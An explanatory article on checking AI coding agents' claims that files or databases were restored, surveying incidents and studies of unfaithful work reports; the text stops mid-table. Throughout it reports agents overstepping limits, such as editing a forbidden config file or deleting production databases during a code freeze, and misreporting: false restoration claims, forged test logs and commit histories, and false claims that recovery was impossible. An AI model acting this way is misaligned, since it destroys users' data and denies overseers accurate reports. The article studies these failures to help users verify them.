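# Checking an AI agent's claim that files or environments were restored

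## What an agent claims when it says a state was restored

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to edit files, run commands and change database records on a user's behalf. Agents sometimes damage what they are working on and then tell the user they have restored it. This is a restoration claim, a type of completion claim, in which an agent states that a task is done. Checking a restoration claim requires comparing the current state of the files, records or settings with evidence of their earlier state. Many users have read only the agent's own account, so they never make this comparison.

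### Issue #8549

In September 2025, a developer was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to patch a live service on Cloudflare Workers, a platform that runs customers' code on Cloudflare's network. The developer told the agent, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, edited the configuration file wrangler.toml anyway, and the system failed to start. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes the case, based on the complaint the developer filed on the code-hosting site GitHub (issue #8549).

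When the developer pointed out the change, the agent replied that it had reverted the file and that `git diff`, which lists differences between versions of files, showed "no changes", but the changes were still there. The agent had also added a library for Amazon's S3 storage service without checking that it works on Cloudflare's platform, and the resulting crash forced an emergency rollback. The developer reported losing several hours to these faults and no longer trusting the tool at all.

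The account comes from the developer. Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed the issue by hand for a wider study of such incidents, but their evidence is the text of the complaint, not a recording of the session. Even so, the case shows two harms that are easily confused. The unauthorized edit broke the service, and the false claim about it then gave the developer a reason to look for the fault elsewhere.

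### Agents, harnesses and state

A language model produces only text, so it needs another program to act for it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. The model receives descriptions of the available tools and writes a tool call, which is a structured request to, for example, read a file or run a shell command. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, executes the call and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and writes the next call. A session can include hundreds of these rounds.

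The model therefore never sees the disk or the database directly. It sees only what its tools print, and a command that deletes a directory may print nothing. The user doesn't see much more. Harnesses often ask for approval before running a command, but the prompt shows the command, not its effects. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

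The state is everything that a restoration should cover, such as files, database rows, settings and running services. A baseline is a record of the state before the change. A state check is a test that reads the actual state instead of the agent's account of it. In issue #8549, an earlier saved version of wrangler.toml could have served as the baseline, and comparing the file on disk with that version would have been a state check.

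Working habits make such checks less likely. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out that developers increasingly hand over a task and come back to a report, without following the steps in between. Some review very little of the code. Agents that resume the work in a later session also depend on notes about what earlier sessions did. If the first reader misses a false claim, it may never be checked again, because whoever continues the work will read the report and not retrace the actions behind it.

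### What the claim asserts

"I reverted the file" is a short sentence with at least four assertions inside it, and each can fail separately.

A claim that a state was restored can leave unclear which objects it covers. The sentence in issue #8549 was about a single configuration file, but "I restored everything" could mean only the files that the agent edited, or also the packages it installed, the rows it changed and the services it stopped. Checking only the project folder can miss damage, since Zhong and colleagues collected many reports of damage outside it, to system files and users' personal documents.

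The claim also refers to an earlier version, and there may be several. A source file has the version that the developer last committed (saved to the project's history in Git, the standard version-control program). It may also have a newer version with uncommitted edits, and a still newer one from just before the agent's mistake. *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, a forum post by a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity, reports that the agent ran a command that erased about 54 files by opening each one for writing before reading it. The user recovered the project from Git but lost the uncommitted work. Calling the files "restored" was accurate if it meant the last commit, but not if it meant their state just before the command ran.

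An agent that says it restored a state also implies that nothing else changed. But a restoration is itself a change, made with the same tools that caused the damage. A command that restores one file can discard edits to twenty others if the agent runs it on a whole directory.

A plain statement that something "is restored" suggests that the speaker has checked. The agent in issue #8549 made this explicit by citing a diff. Yang and colleagues set a useful standard, which is that evidence for a claim has to match the claim's object, its conditions and the state it refers to. The evidence in the Antigravity incident didn't meet this standard, because the successful build that the agent had reported took place before the destructive command and so was no evidence about the files afterwards.

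An agent could state all of this explicitly. For example, it could write that wrangler.toml now matches the version in the last commit, that it compared the two after restoring the file, and that it has not examined any other file. A user can test each part of that statement, and the last part makes clear that the claim covers only wrangler.toml.

### Ways the claim can be false

The failures take several forms, and a check that catches one may miss another.

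- The agent did nothing. In one report in Zhong and colleagues' collection, OpenAI's Codex deleted uncommitted files twice and then invented claims of having restored them from Git, which normally holds no copy of uncommitted work.
- The agent restored only part of the state. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, found agents that completed their assigned tasks in simulated personal apps while a duplicate payment remained.
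- The agent restored the wrong version. Another user in Zhong and colleagues' collection described how Claude Code deleted unstaged files, brought in old ones as a supposed recovery, and then deleted everything again.
- The agent rewrote the content from the model's memory. In a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, *More deleting my files*, a user had asked only to move some files. The agent tried to re-create them from nothing, failed, and deleted the originals.
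- The agent erased later work. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, showed that undoing the creation of a database table by dropping it can also destroy a row that someone has added since.

Rewriting from memory is probably the hardest of these to notice when it partly succeeds. A language model can write a plausible version of a file that it read earlier in the session, or of one that it never read. The new file may have the right name and even run, while a constant or a comment differs from the original. *Trace2Eval* (2026) distinguishes copying from reconstructing when it rebuilds old project folders from session records. One agent recovers the file contents that appear in the record, a second fills in missing files, and a third fetches resources from their original sources. The system keeps evidence records that distinguish inferred contents from retrieved ones. Without such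 a label, a user who hears that a file "is back" can't tell whether the agent retrieved its contents or inferred them.

An agent's statement that it restored a state may be literally correct even when the restoration erased later work. Waghmare and Sufi restored saved copies of whole files after a second writer had edited them, which brought back the starting contents exactly but removed the second writer's legitimate changes. In the database case, too, the result looked just as it had before the agent acted. Both restorations would pass a check that only compared the result with the baseline. An agent can also lose work by treating the user's own edits as clutter. In one report that Zhong and colleagues cite, Codex discarded a user's unrelated uncommitted changes so that a proposed code change would look "clean".

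### False claims of impossibility

Agents can also wrongly say that recovery is impossible. This may do as much harm as a false claim of restoration, because a user who believes it stops looking and may overwrite the copy that would have solved the problem.

A claim that a state cannot be restored is much harder to support than to refute, because one working route to recovery refutes it, while supporting it requires an argument that no route exists. Dokme and colleagues collected 129 errors from agents' task attempts and tried to determine whether each could be fixed before testing any agent on them. They counted a fix as demonstrated only after carrying it out with permitted actions on a restored copy of the environment. They counted a fix as impossible only if the environment's code showed that no available operation could produce the desired result. They found that 57 errors had a demonstrated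 fix, 15 were impossible to fix, and 57 remained unknown.

Researchers with access to the environment's code had to leave that many cases open, so an agent that says the data are gone after a few failed commands is usually claiming more than it has established. An accurate report would be "I tried these two methods and neither worked." In the agent's defense, Dokme and colleagues caution that a demonstrated fix shows that a correction exists, not that an agent had the information to find it.

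People make the same mistake. The user who wrote *More deleting my files* said that the originals couldn't be recovered, that they weren't in the recycle bin, and that undelete software couldn't find them. Someone replied with two other places to look, the editor's automatic checkpoints and its timeline of earlier file versions. The user answered that restoring the files was not the issue.

### False reports and lies

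The agent in issue #8549 did not necessarily lie. To lie, in the ordinary sense, is to say something you believe is false in order to mislead. The evidence in most studies cannot establish that belief or intent, because researchers find only a mismatch between an agent's words and the logs, file contents or a user's description.

The terms used for false claims can suggest that an agent meant to mislead. Al Hasan and Biswas file issue #8549 under "Deception", which they define as an unsupported claim to have taken an action or investigated a problem. They reserve "Fabrication" for cases where the agent also forges evidence, such as a fake test log. They state that both terms describe observable patterns in the output, not the model's intent. Zhong and colleagues write that some agents lie, and they count the made-up recovery with old files as an example, but they rely on public reports, which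 are weak evidence of what a model had registered when it wrote.

Yang and colleagues prefer the term "unfaithful" and divide unfaithful claims into those that conflict with the records and those that go beyond what the records establish. A claim of the second kind may still be true. For example, an agent that says "restored" without checking the file has made an unsupported claim, even if the file is correct.

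The wording of issue #8549 fits several possible explanations. The agent may never have tried to revert the file. It may have tried, failed and overlooked the failure. Or it may have run `git diff` and got no output, because without arguments that command omits staged or committed changes. The developer is in the same position in each case, and the remedy is to look at the file.

An agent's false report that a state was restored can be a sincere error, meaning that the report follows from the information the model had. Such errors have some recurring causes, and the most common is probably a misleading success message. Dokme and colleagues note that when an agent in a telecom task switches on roaming for the wrong phone line, the system returns a success message because the operation did succeed. The same happens when an agent runs a restore command on the wrong folder. The message confirms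 only that the command ran, so the intended folder may still lack the intended content.

Agents also conclude more from real output than it supports. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line showing that the checker had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, then announced "All clean." A later check found a formatting error. In another session, the agent reported that a fix was live and healthy in production, based on a health result from an older version. A third agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", but it had pushed them to a different branch from the one the user's request was about.

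*Lost in Recovery* (2026) documents cases where agents that operate a desktop through its screen wrongly assumed that a restored state matched the intended one. In one example, a terminal window covered the screen after an imperfect restoration, and the agent carried on as if the font menu underneath were still open.

Sometimes an agent wrongly reports that a file was restored because its tool returned a false message. Zhong and colleagues list a bug report about Cline, another coding agent, whose editing tool emptied a file when it could not find the text it was supposed to replace, then returned a message that it had reverted the change. A model that repeats this message describes its tool's output correctly, even though the file is still empty. A reviewer won't find the error by comparing the model's report with the session transcript, because the two agree.

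## Documented incidents of false recovery claims

Six incidents in which an agent destroyed a user's data attracted wide attention between July 2025 and November 2026. In two of them, the agent told the user that recovery was impossible, but the user then got the data back. In the other four, the agent admitted the damage, and no published account shows it making a false claim about recovery. News stories tend not to distinguish between the two kinds.

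As far as these reports show, none of the six agents falsely told a user that lost data had been restored. Developers' bug reports about smaller losses do contain such claims, including the one in issue #8549.

### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit and posting about it. Replit is a service that builds and hosts apps from plain-language instructions. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent was to change nothing without his permission, but the agent deleted the project's database. Fortune reported the loss of data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

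The agent admitted the deletion when Lemkin questioned it. It also told him that he could not reverse it because Replit's rollback function did not cover databases and the agent had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin repeated these reasons in a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He believed the agent at first, but on July 19 he wrote, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

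Replit's documentation already contradicted the first reason. According to the quick-start guide, as quoted in The Stack (2025), a rollback returns an app to an earlier checkpoint and discards everything done since, including database changes. Anyone could have checked this in a few minutes without touching the damaged system. The second reason was about the condition of a particular database, which couldn't be checked in a manual, and it took an actual rollback to refute it.

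Lemkin's statement that the rollback worked is good evidence that usable data came back, but weaker evidence that every row did. A quick look at the tables would not have been enough to confirm a full recovery, because this agent had a record of inventing data. Lemkin complained that it had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and that it had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. When an agent has invented data before, a full table proves little without a baseline to compare it with.

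According to Fortune, Lemkin thought the agent was wrong because it had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options existed. It is unclear from the public evidence which is true, partly because, as The Stack noted, Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. The Stack suggested that he should have read the manual. That criticism is partly fair, but Replit promoted its service to people with no coding skills, who are the least likely to know that the manual could show that the agent was wrong.

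Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable, and said the company had backups and a one-click restore for a project's entire state. Replit then began separating each app's development database, where the agent works, from the production database that holds live data. It also announced improvements to rollback and a planning mode in which users can discuss changes with the agent without it making any. These measures limit what an agent can destroy and make recovery easier, but they do not make the agent's statements about recovery more accurate. The remaining protection is to challenge those statements, as Lemkin later told Fortune he should have done.

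### William Baude's syllabus, November 2026

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, wrote in a public post that he asked Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. When he returned, he said, it had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reported the post on November 6.

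PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) printed a Polish translation of the message the agent had left. In it, the agent admitted that it had accidentally deleted the final version of the fall 2026 syllabus and notes from a 2023 class, and said there was no way to restore them. It also mentioned a faulty citation it had found while checking the pages. Baude recovered the files through Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions of stored files.

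Claude's admission was accurate, but its statement about recovery was false. It may still have had some basis for that statement. If it looked only at the local disk, it could easily have found no copy there, and "I can't restore these from here" might have been true. Cross (2026) pointed out in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that Claude could not access the version history. This protected the old versions from Claude, but it also made it hard for Claude to judge whether any existed. Nobody has disclosed which Claude model Baude used or through what interface it accessed his files, so its recovery tools are unknown.

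Lemkin and Baude each received a frank confession together with a false statement about recovery. The two statements need different evidence, although admitting a serious mistake can make the agent seem truthful about recovery too. The agent could learn of the deletion from its own commands, but whether another copy existed depended on systems it may never have examined.

### Gemini CLI, July 2025

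In the remaining incidents, the agent acknowledged what it had done. One began when Anuraag Gupta, a product manager experimenting with Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, asked it to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent acted as if it had worked and issued the commands to move them.

Gupta later published the session with an analysis. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that does not exist can rename the file to the folder's intended name. If several files are moved to the same destination this way, each overwrites the one before, leaving only the last. The agent treated the moves as successful until it looked for the files. It then told Gupta that it had lost his data and called the failure irreversible.

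No one has shown that last statement to be false. The agent wrongly assumed that the folder existed, and it could have caught the mistake by listing the parent directory before moving anything. An agent's plan to "just move everything back" can also fail in this situation, because the files never arrived at the destination.

### PocketOS and Railway, April 2026

In April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reproduces the explanation the agent wrote for the founder, Jer Crane. The agent had run into mismatched credentials and decided on its own to fix the problem by deleting a database volume, the storage unit that held the data. Crane said three months of reservations were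 gone.

In the same explanation, the agent called deleting a volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". It was describing a type of action while answering a question about why it had acted, and it did not report having looked for a way to recover the data. The statement is therefore not another false claim that recovery was impossible, even though the data did come back.

Its description also matched how the service worked at the time. Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, explained this in a blog post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). A person who deleted a volume on Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command through the API, the interface for software, deleted the volume immediately, with no way to undo it.

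According to Tom's Hardware, the provider, Railway, first indicated to Crane that it could recover neither the database nor any backup. On April 27 Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full. For about two days he had good reason to believe the data were lost, because Railway was best placed to know. Its interface may have added to the confusion, since one of the changes Railway announced was to stop showing available backups as unavailable.

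Railway also extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API, so customers can now undo those as well. It is reconsidering how much a single access token should allow a program to do. If an agent claims that a volume is gone for good, a user can test the claim by trying the undo. A customer who believes a false claim that recovery is impossible may let the 48 hours pass and lose the volume permanently.

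### The Claude Opus 5 backup, August 2026

A Reddit user asked Claude Opus 5 to back up a Windows computer. The agent made the backup, then came to believe it had put the copy in the wrong place. While trying to remove that copy, it deleted the user's profile folder, where Windows keeps a person's documents, settings and desktop.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* attributed the error to confusion over paths. The agent seems to have been working in a Unix-style shell, where the Windows folder `C:\Users` appears as `/c/Users`. It mistook `/c/Users` for a stray temporary copy and ran `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation.

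The agent replied, "Sorry, typo." It admitted an error, but "typo" is a poor description of deleting the wrong folder after misidentifying it. The agent said nothing about recovering the files, and whether the user got them back is unknown.

The case still matters for restoration claims because the agent did the damage while undoing what it took to be its own mistake. Cleaning up a misplaced backup meant deleting data, though it probably seemed safer to anyone watching than making the backup had. Listing the folder's contents first would have revealed the user's files.

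### The 48,000 files, September 2026

The largest loss by number of files also came from a cleanup. The fullest account is Antipov (2026), *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. A developer was using Claude Code on Windows to work on software that analyzes historical stock-options data, and wanted the agent to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project. The agent found that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy.

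The mirror contained 614 directory junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The agent's script left the junctions in place but followed them and deleted files in the working project. It finished in 103 seconds and logged 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The developer concluded that the other 48,218 were live files.

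After the script had finished, the agent told the developer to stop and read, and said it had broken something. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that it also apologized. There is no sign that the agent claimed to have restored anything or misjudged the chances of recovery. Those chances were poor because the deletions had reached the folder where Git keeps the project's local history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* described the file history as unrecoverable.

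In this incident, the script's log was better evidence of the damage than the agent's apology, because it included a total that the developer could break down. But a file reached through a junction can appear in such a log under a path inside the mirror, so an entry may look like harmless cleanup when the file was part of the live project.

### What case reports can and cannot show

A single well-supported case is enough to establish that a failure happens. Lemkin's rollback and Baude's Dropbox history show that agents sometimes declare data lost when it is recoverable. In both cases, the error came to light because the user tried to recover the data anyway.

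Published cases are a biased sample because some false claims are never discovered. If an agent wrongly says that files can't be recovered and the user believes it, the incident is reported as data loss, if it is reported at all. False claims of restoration stay hidden until somebody opens the file or runs the program. Some incidents in which an agent admitted the damage could also contain unrecognized errors about recovery, since outsiders can't tell how thoroughly the users searched for recoverable data.

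Case reports cannot show how often any of this happens, because they don't count the sessions in which agents deleted nothing, or deleted a file, restored it properly and said so. Journalists also choose striking cases, such as a wiped database with a written confession, over routine ones, such as a configuration file that an agent wrongly says it reverted. Accounts can also overstate the stakes. The Stack thought "production" a rather grand word for Lemkin's database, which belonged to a project he had built quickly to test Replit. The Reddit user with the backup wrote that Claude had wiped an "entire drive", but the command quoted in Tom's Hardware named only the profile folder.

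The six accounts also differ in how well anyone can check them. In the Replit and PocketOS incidents, the company that held the data confirmed the deletion, so the basic facts do not rest on the customer's word alone. Baude is a named person who published the agent's message. The Opus 5 case and the case of the 48,000 files each rest on a single Reddit post, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported that the post about the 48,000 files has since disappeared. Antipov noted that nobody had independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

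The number of articles about an incident adds little evidence, because some only repeat earlier reports. SC Media UK relied on TechRadar, which relied on the Reddit post, and PC Format took Baude's story from Tom's Hardware. Retelling can also introduce errors. Mallett, for instance, described Cursor as "operated by Anthropic", but Cursor is a separate product that can run Anthropic's models.

The agent's own explanation deserves the same caution. The Replit agent said that it had "panicked", and several outlets reported this as fact, but the model generated that explanation when its user demanded one. Evidence of what the agent did comes from the commands it ran and the state of the database, rather than from this explanation.

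Users can also blame the wrong program. In a case discussed on Hacker News, a developer accused Claude Code of resetting a project to the version on the remote server every ten minutes, which destroyed all uncommitted changes to files tracked by Git. The complaint looked thorough and included process monitoring every tenth of a second. A commenter who investigated replied that Claude Code had no code that ran such a command, and guessed that the developer had asked Claude to run the reset on a schedule. The developer then found that the resets came from a tool they had written and were running locally for testing. Another commenter remarked that turning Claude off for ten minutes would have tested the accusation.

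## How often reports prove false in issue trackers and recorded sessions

Individual incidents show that agents misreport their work, but not how often. Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports from recorded coding sessions and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of them, which is the closest figure to a rate. Other researchers have counted public complaints, or moments when a developer objected to what an agent had done, so their percentages measure something narrower. None of these researchers counted restoration claims separately.

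### Collections of complaints

Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blog posts and the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of security flaws. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They labeled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its labels.

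The figures on harm come from 207 of these reports, 158 with confirmed harm and 49 with a demonstrated attack. The other 83 reports described weaknesses with no demonstrated effect.

Where a report showed how the agent reacted, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened, 21% recognized the harm and apologized, and 11% lied about it (the researchers' term). Only some of the lies were about recovery. One agent made up recovery steps, but another claimed to have fixed all the bugs when it had fixed none, and a third generated fake test results.

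The 11% also leaves out false statements by agents that hadn't noticed the damage, such as one that wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. The share of complaints that involve a false statement by the agent is therefore probably higher.

Zhong and colleagues also recorded whether users could get their data back. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was unrecoverable (23% total losses and 17% partial), 31% was easy to undo, for example with a Git command, and 29% took substantial effort to undo. An agent that told all of these users that recovery was impossible would have been wrong about 60% of the time. The 40% includes leaked passwords and keys, which nobody can make secret again, as well as lost files. It also reflects only what users knew when they wrote, and some may have given up too early.

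Al Hasan and Biswas worked from a larger pool, 16,586 issues filed on the GitHub pages of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures, which left 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547. The researchers then labeled each incident with every type of failure it involved. Three of the types concern what the agent told the user:

- In 86 incidents (15.7%), the agent claimed to have taken an action or looked into a problem without evidence that it had. Issue #8549, with its false claim of a reverted file, is one of these.
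- In 53 incidents (9.7%), the agent forged evidence. After causing a crash, one agent invented a Git commit history that put the blame elsewhere.
- In 50 incidents (9.1%), the agent presented a flawed or unchecked solution with a confidence that discouraged the user from checking it. One agent called its code ready for production when the code had 16 serious security holes.

Al Hasan and Biswas add these up to 189 incidents, but one incident can carry several labels, so the number of distinct incidents could be anywhere from 86 to 189, or 16% to 35% of the total. When they coded the agents' behavior a second way, by the user's task, they counted 60 cases of fabrication in bug-fixing alone, more than the 53 in the whole taxonomy. The counts are good evidence that false reports often accompany serious failures, but the exact percentages depend on the coding.

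The sample also skews toward bad outcomes. The researchers rated 326 of the 547 incidents high or critical in severity, and 170 involved data loss. They caution that issue trackers overrepresent visible, severe failures, and that a collection of only failures can't be used to estimate how likely a failure is.

A third collection comes from ROGUE-AI, a system that collects public reports of agent incidents and rebuilds some of them as offline tests (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026, *Replication of Agentic Security Events*). It gathered 253 reports and compared each with the most detailed source it could open. The sources confirmed 168 as recorded and another 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model name. They contradicted two, and seven remained unconfirmed. One of the two contradicted reports said that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television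 show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

Further screening left 199 incidents in which an action the agent chose had caused the harm. Of these, 63 dated from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. Incidents that involved an attacker grew only from 50 to 59, while those without one rose from 13 to 77. The growth could come from less careful agents, wider use or more press attention. The catalog doesn't record how much agents were used, so it can't be used to calculate a rate of incidents. Of the 72 incidents that hurt somebody outside a test or demonstration, 32 involved data loss, the most common harm.

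The rebuilt incidents give better evidence about reports than the catalog does. Wang and colleagues ran current models on them and used ordinary program code, rather than the agent's account, to check whether harm had occurred. In sessions with harm, the final message omitted or denied it in 77 of 136 cases (57%) for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 18 of 49 (37%) for GPT-5.6-luna. These counts include sessions that no user would have complained about, because the message gave no reason for suspicion. But they don't separate omissions from denials, and some of the agents may not have known they had done harm.

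### Episodes of pushback

Complaints on issue trackers come from people annoyed enough to file them. Recorded sessions also capture smaller failures, where the developer tells the agent it is wrong and moves on.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 recorded sessions with coding agents from 1,639 code repositories. Of these, 14,789 came from SpecStory, a tool that saves conversations with coding agents. The other 5,785 came from SWE-chat, a public dataset that developers join by installing Entire.io, a logging tool that publishes their sessions alongside their code (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, *SWE-chat*, 2026).

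Tang and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.4, read each session and extract every episode in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass discarded episodes that the quoted conversation did not support, leaving 16,118 of the original 29,896. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine.

The model labeled 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,640, as inaccurate self-reporting. The label covers false claims of success, reports of actions the agent never took, and overstatements of how much it had covered. In one session, a developer asked for a full recheck of a task. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place and the feature worked, but the developer's next message reported an error about a missing database column.

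The share was higher in command-line sessions (26.66%) than in sessions inside a code editor (20.36%). This may be partly because developers tend to hand over larger tasks on the command line and watch less closely, but the two groups also used different agents for different work.

The second pass may have removed some false restoration claims. It removed episodes about an agent allegedly not doing what it had said if the log showed only the agent's words and not its tool calls. This was the most common reason for removal, at about 4,900 episodes. The precaution was sensible, since an agent may have edited a file without the log showing it. But it also covers claims such as "I reverted the file", which can't be checked from a log without tool calls.

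Tang and colleagues also report that inaccurate self-reporting has grown as a share of episodes, while the overall rate of episodes per user message has fallen. The share can grow without an increase in false reports. If 20 of 100 episodes involve a false report, and better coding eliminates 40 of the other 80, the share rises from 20% to 33% with the same number of false reports. The share rose in both command-line and editor sessions, but neither rise was statistically significant, so part of the overall increase may come from the growing proportion of command-line sessions in the later months.

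Agents corrected themselves without prompting in 2.99% of the 1,504 episodes where the log showed a resolution. This figure understates self-correction, because the researchers found episodes by looking for a developer's objection and so missed errors that an agent fixed before anyone objected.

### What unfaithful reports get wrong

Yang and colleagues searched 1,221 of Tang and colleagues' examples of inaccurate self-reporting for cases in which the user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They found 395 such claims and compared each one with the record of the session. They could establish exactly what was wrong with 339, which they sorted into eleven subtypes in four categories.

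| Category | Subtype | Claims | What is wrong with the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations (45 claims, 13.3%) | Quantities | 11 | A number conflicts with the record or goes beyond it |
| | Action history | 13 | It misstates whether or when an action happened, or what the action changed |
| | Check outcomes | 21 | It gives a verdict that the check did not produce |
| Misattributed evidence (28 claims, 8.3%) | Source | 3 | It names the wrong origin for some information |
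| | Object | 13 | It credits work on one thing to another |
| | Version or state | 12 | It credits work on one version to another |
| Overstated success (235 claims, 69.3%) | Completeness | 110 | It calls the work complete when a required part is missing |
| | Conditions | 71 | It promises behavior that fails under some included condition |
| | Intermediate results | 56 | It treats a real edit or partial check as proof that something works |
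| Faulty explanations (42 claims, 12.4%) | Causes | 25 | It presents a guess about a cause as established |
| | Technical rules | 17 | It states an incorrect rule about how a tool or program behaves |

A claim can belong to more than one subtype, so the counts add up to more than 339. Two of the researchers coded the claims independently, and their agreement was good, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.757 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

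More than two thirds of the claims overstated success, sometimes alongside real edits and passing checks. In one session, a user reported that a program's database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and wrote that this "ensures tables exist", but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The fix looked plausible in the edited file, but the new code discarded every command it was supposed to run because each block of commands began with a comment.

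Another session involved a task closer to restoration, which was to make sure that database tables had the same indexes, the structures that speed up searches, whether a table was new, rebuilt or recovered. The agent wrote the code, two tests comparing indexes passed, and it reported "All tasks complete." But the tests had not covered tables that already had a composite key, meaning a key made of several columns. For those tables, the code stopped before the step that restored the indexes, so any missing indexes would have stayed missing.

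The claims about versions resemble a restoration claim that names the wrong version. One agent fixed a release script and told the user that the fix was "already on that PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes to a project). The project had merged the pull request more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix, so the merged code didn't contain it. The fix was on the branch, the separate line of development where the agent had saved it. A user who looked there would have found the fix and might have believed the whole statement. Checking the merged version would have exposed the error.

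A reported total can also include an action the agent didn't finish. One agent reported that it had updated seven places in an interface to show an explanatory label. In one of them, it had only added the supporting code, and the label never appeared. A claim to have restored seven files could be wrong in the same way, and a user who opened two or three of them would probably miss the error.

In all of these cases, a user noticed the error and the agent then admitted it. Errors that are hard to notice, such as a file rebuilt from memory with one changed constant, are probably underrepresented, so the proportions in the table may not hold for unfaithful reports in general.

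### The cost of a challenged report

Yang and colleagues followed 286 cases from the original report to the last activity that dealt with the problem. On average, users needed 4.29 further turns and agents made 35 tool calls. The agents' recorded response and execution time averaged 12.71 minutes, with a median of 5.57 minutes, and exceeded 32 minutes in a tenth of cases. These times exclude the user's reading, testing and typing, so users spent longer on the problem than the figures show.

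Part of the work was correcting records that already contained the false report. One agent created four files listing pending tasks and reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14, when the correct total was 10. After the user questioned the number, the agent had to correct the project's status file, and the correction had to go through a pull request to reach the main version. The miscount was harmless, but a false claim that files were restored could enter a status file the same way.

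Users also expressed dissatisfaction more often in these cases. A language model, whose labels the researchers reviewed, classified 40.28% of their messages as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions. The share was still 30.71% without the user's first challenge in each case. However, the comparison messages did not come from sessions with similar problems, so some of the difference may reflect irritation with software that didn't work rather than with the agent's false reports.

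### A sample of ordinary reports

To find out how common unfaithful claims are, Yang and colleagues needed reports that hadn't been chosen for being wrong. They randomly drew 500 SWE-chat sessions they hadn't used before and selected one report from each where they could. After removing out-of-scope reports and those they couldn't classify, they had 435. One researcher compared every report with the preceding conversation and tool results, and another verified the labels.

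A claim counted as unfaithful only if there was evidence against it or it asserted something identifiable beyond what the records showed. The absence of a test was not enough. By this standard, 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of these, 62 contained one, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more.

This figure is for whole reports, and longer reports have more chances to go wrong. The share of individual claims that were unfaithful is lower. Based on details Yang and colleagues published about a later test on 409 of the reports, 484 of 2,356 claims were unfaithful, or about 21%.

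A false claim does not always cause harm. One agent said a list had "infinite scroll" when the user had to press a button to load more, but no one would lose data over that error. On the other hand, some claims remained unresolved because the evidence was missing, and any of those could also have been false.

Yang and colleagues caution that their figure is "not a corpus-wide prevalence estimate", partly because selecting one report per session gives reports unequal chances of inclusion. Even a simple random sample of 435 would have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. The sessions may also differ from ordinary use. The developers in SWE-chat are early adopters who agreed to publish their sessions, and about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. The logging tool links sessions to saved code, so a session whose results the developer threw away may be missing from the data.

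A session can go well overall and still end in an inaccurate report. In the current release of the dataset, Baumann and colleagues found that an automated judge gave 87.5% of sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100. But users interrupted the agent or pushed back in about half of all turns.

### FaithDetector

Checking 435 reports by hand is slow, so Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to check them automatically. It gives a language model, GPT-6 Astra, each complete report and the record of the work before it, but not any later objection from the user. The model uses the taxonomy to pick out the checkable claims, compares each with the record, and labels it faithful or unfaithful, with evidence and a reason.

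As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims in the report. They scored both methods against the human labels for the 2,356 claims.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
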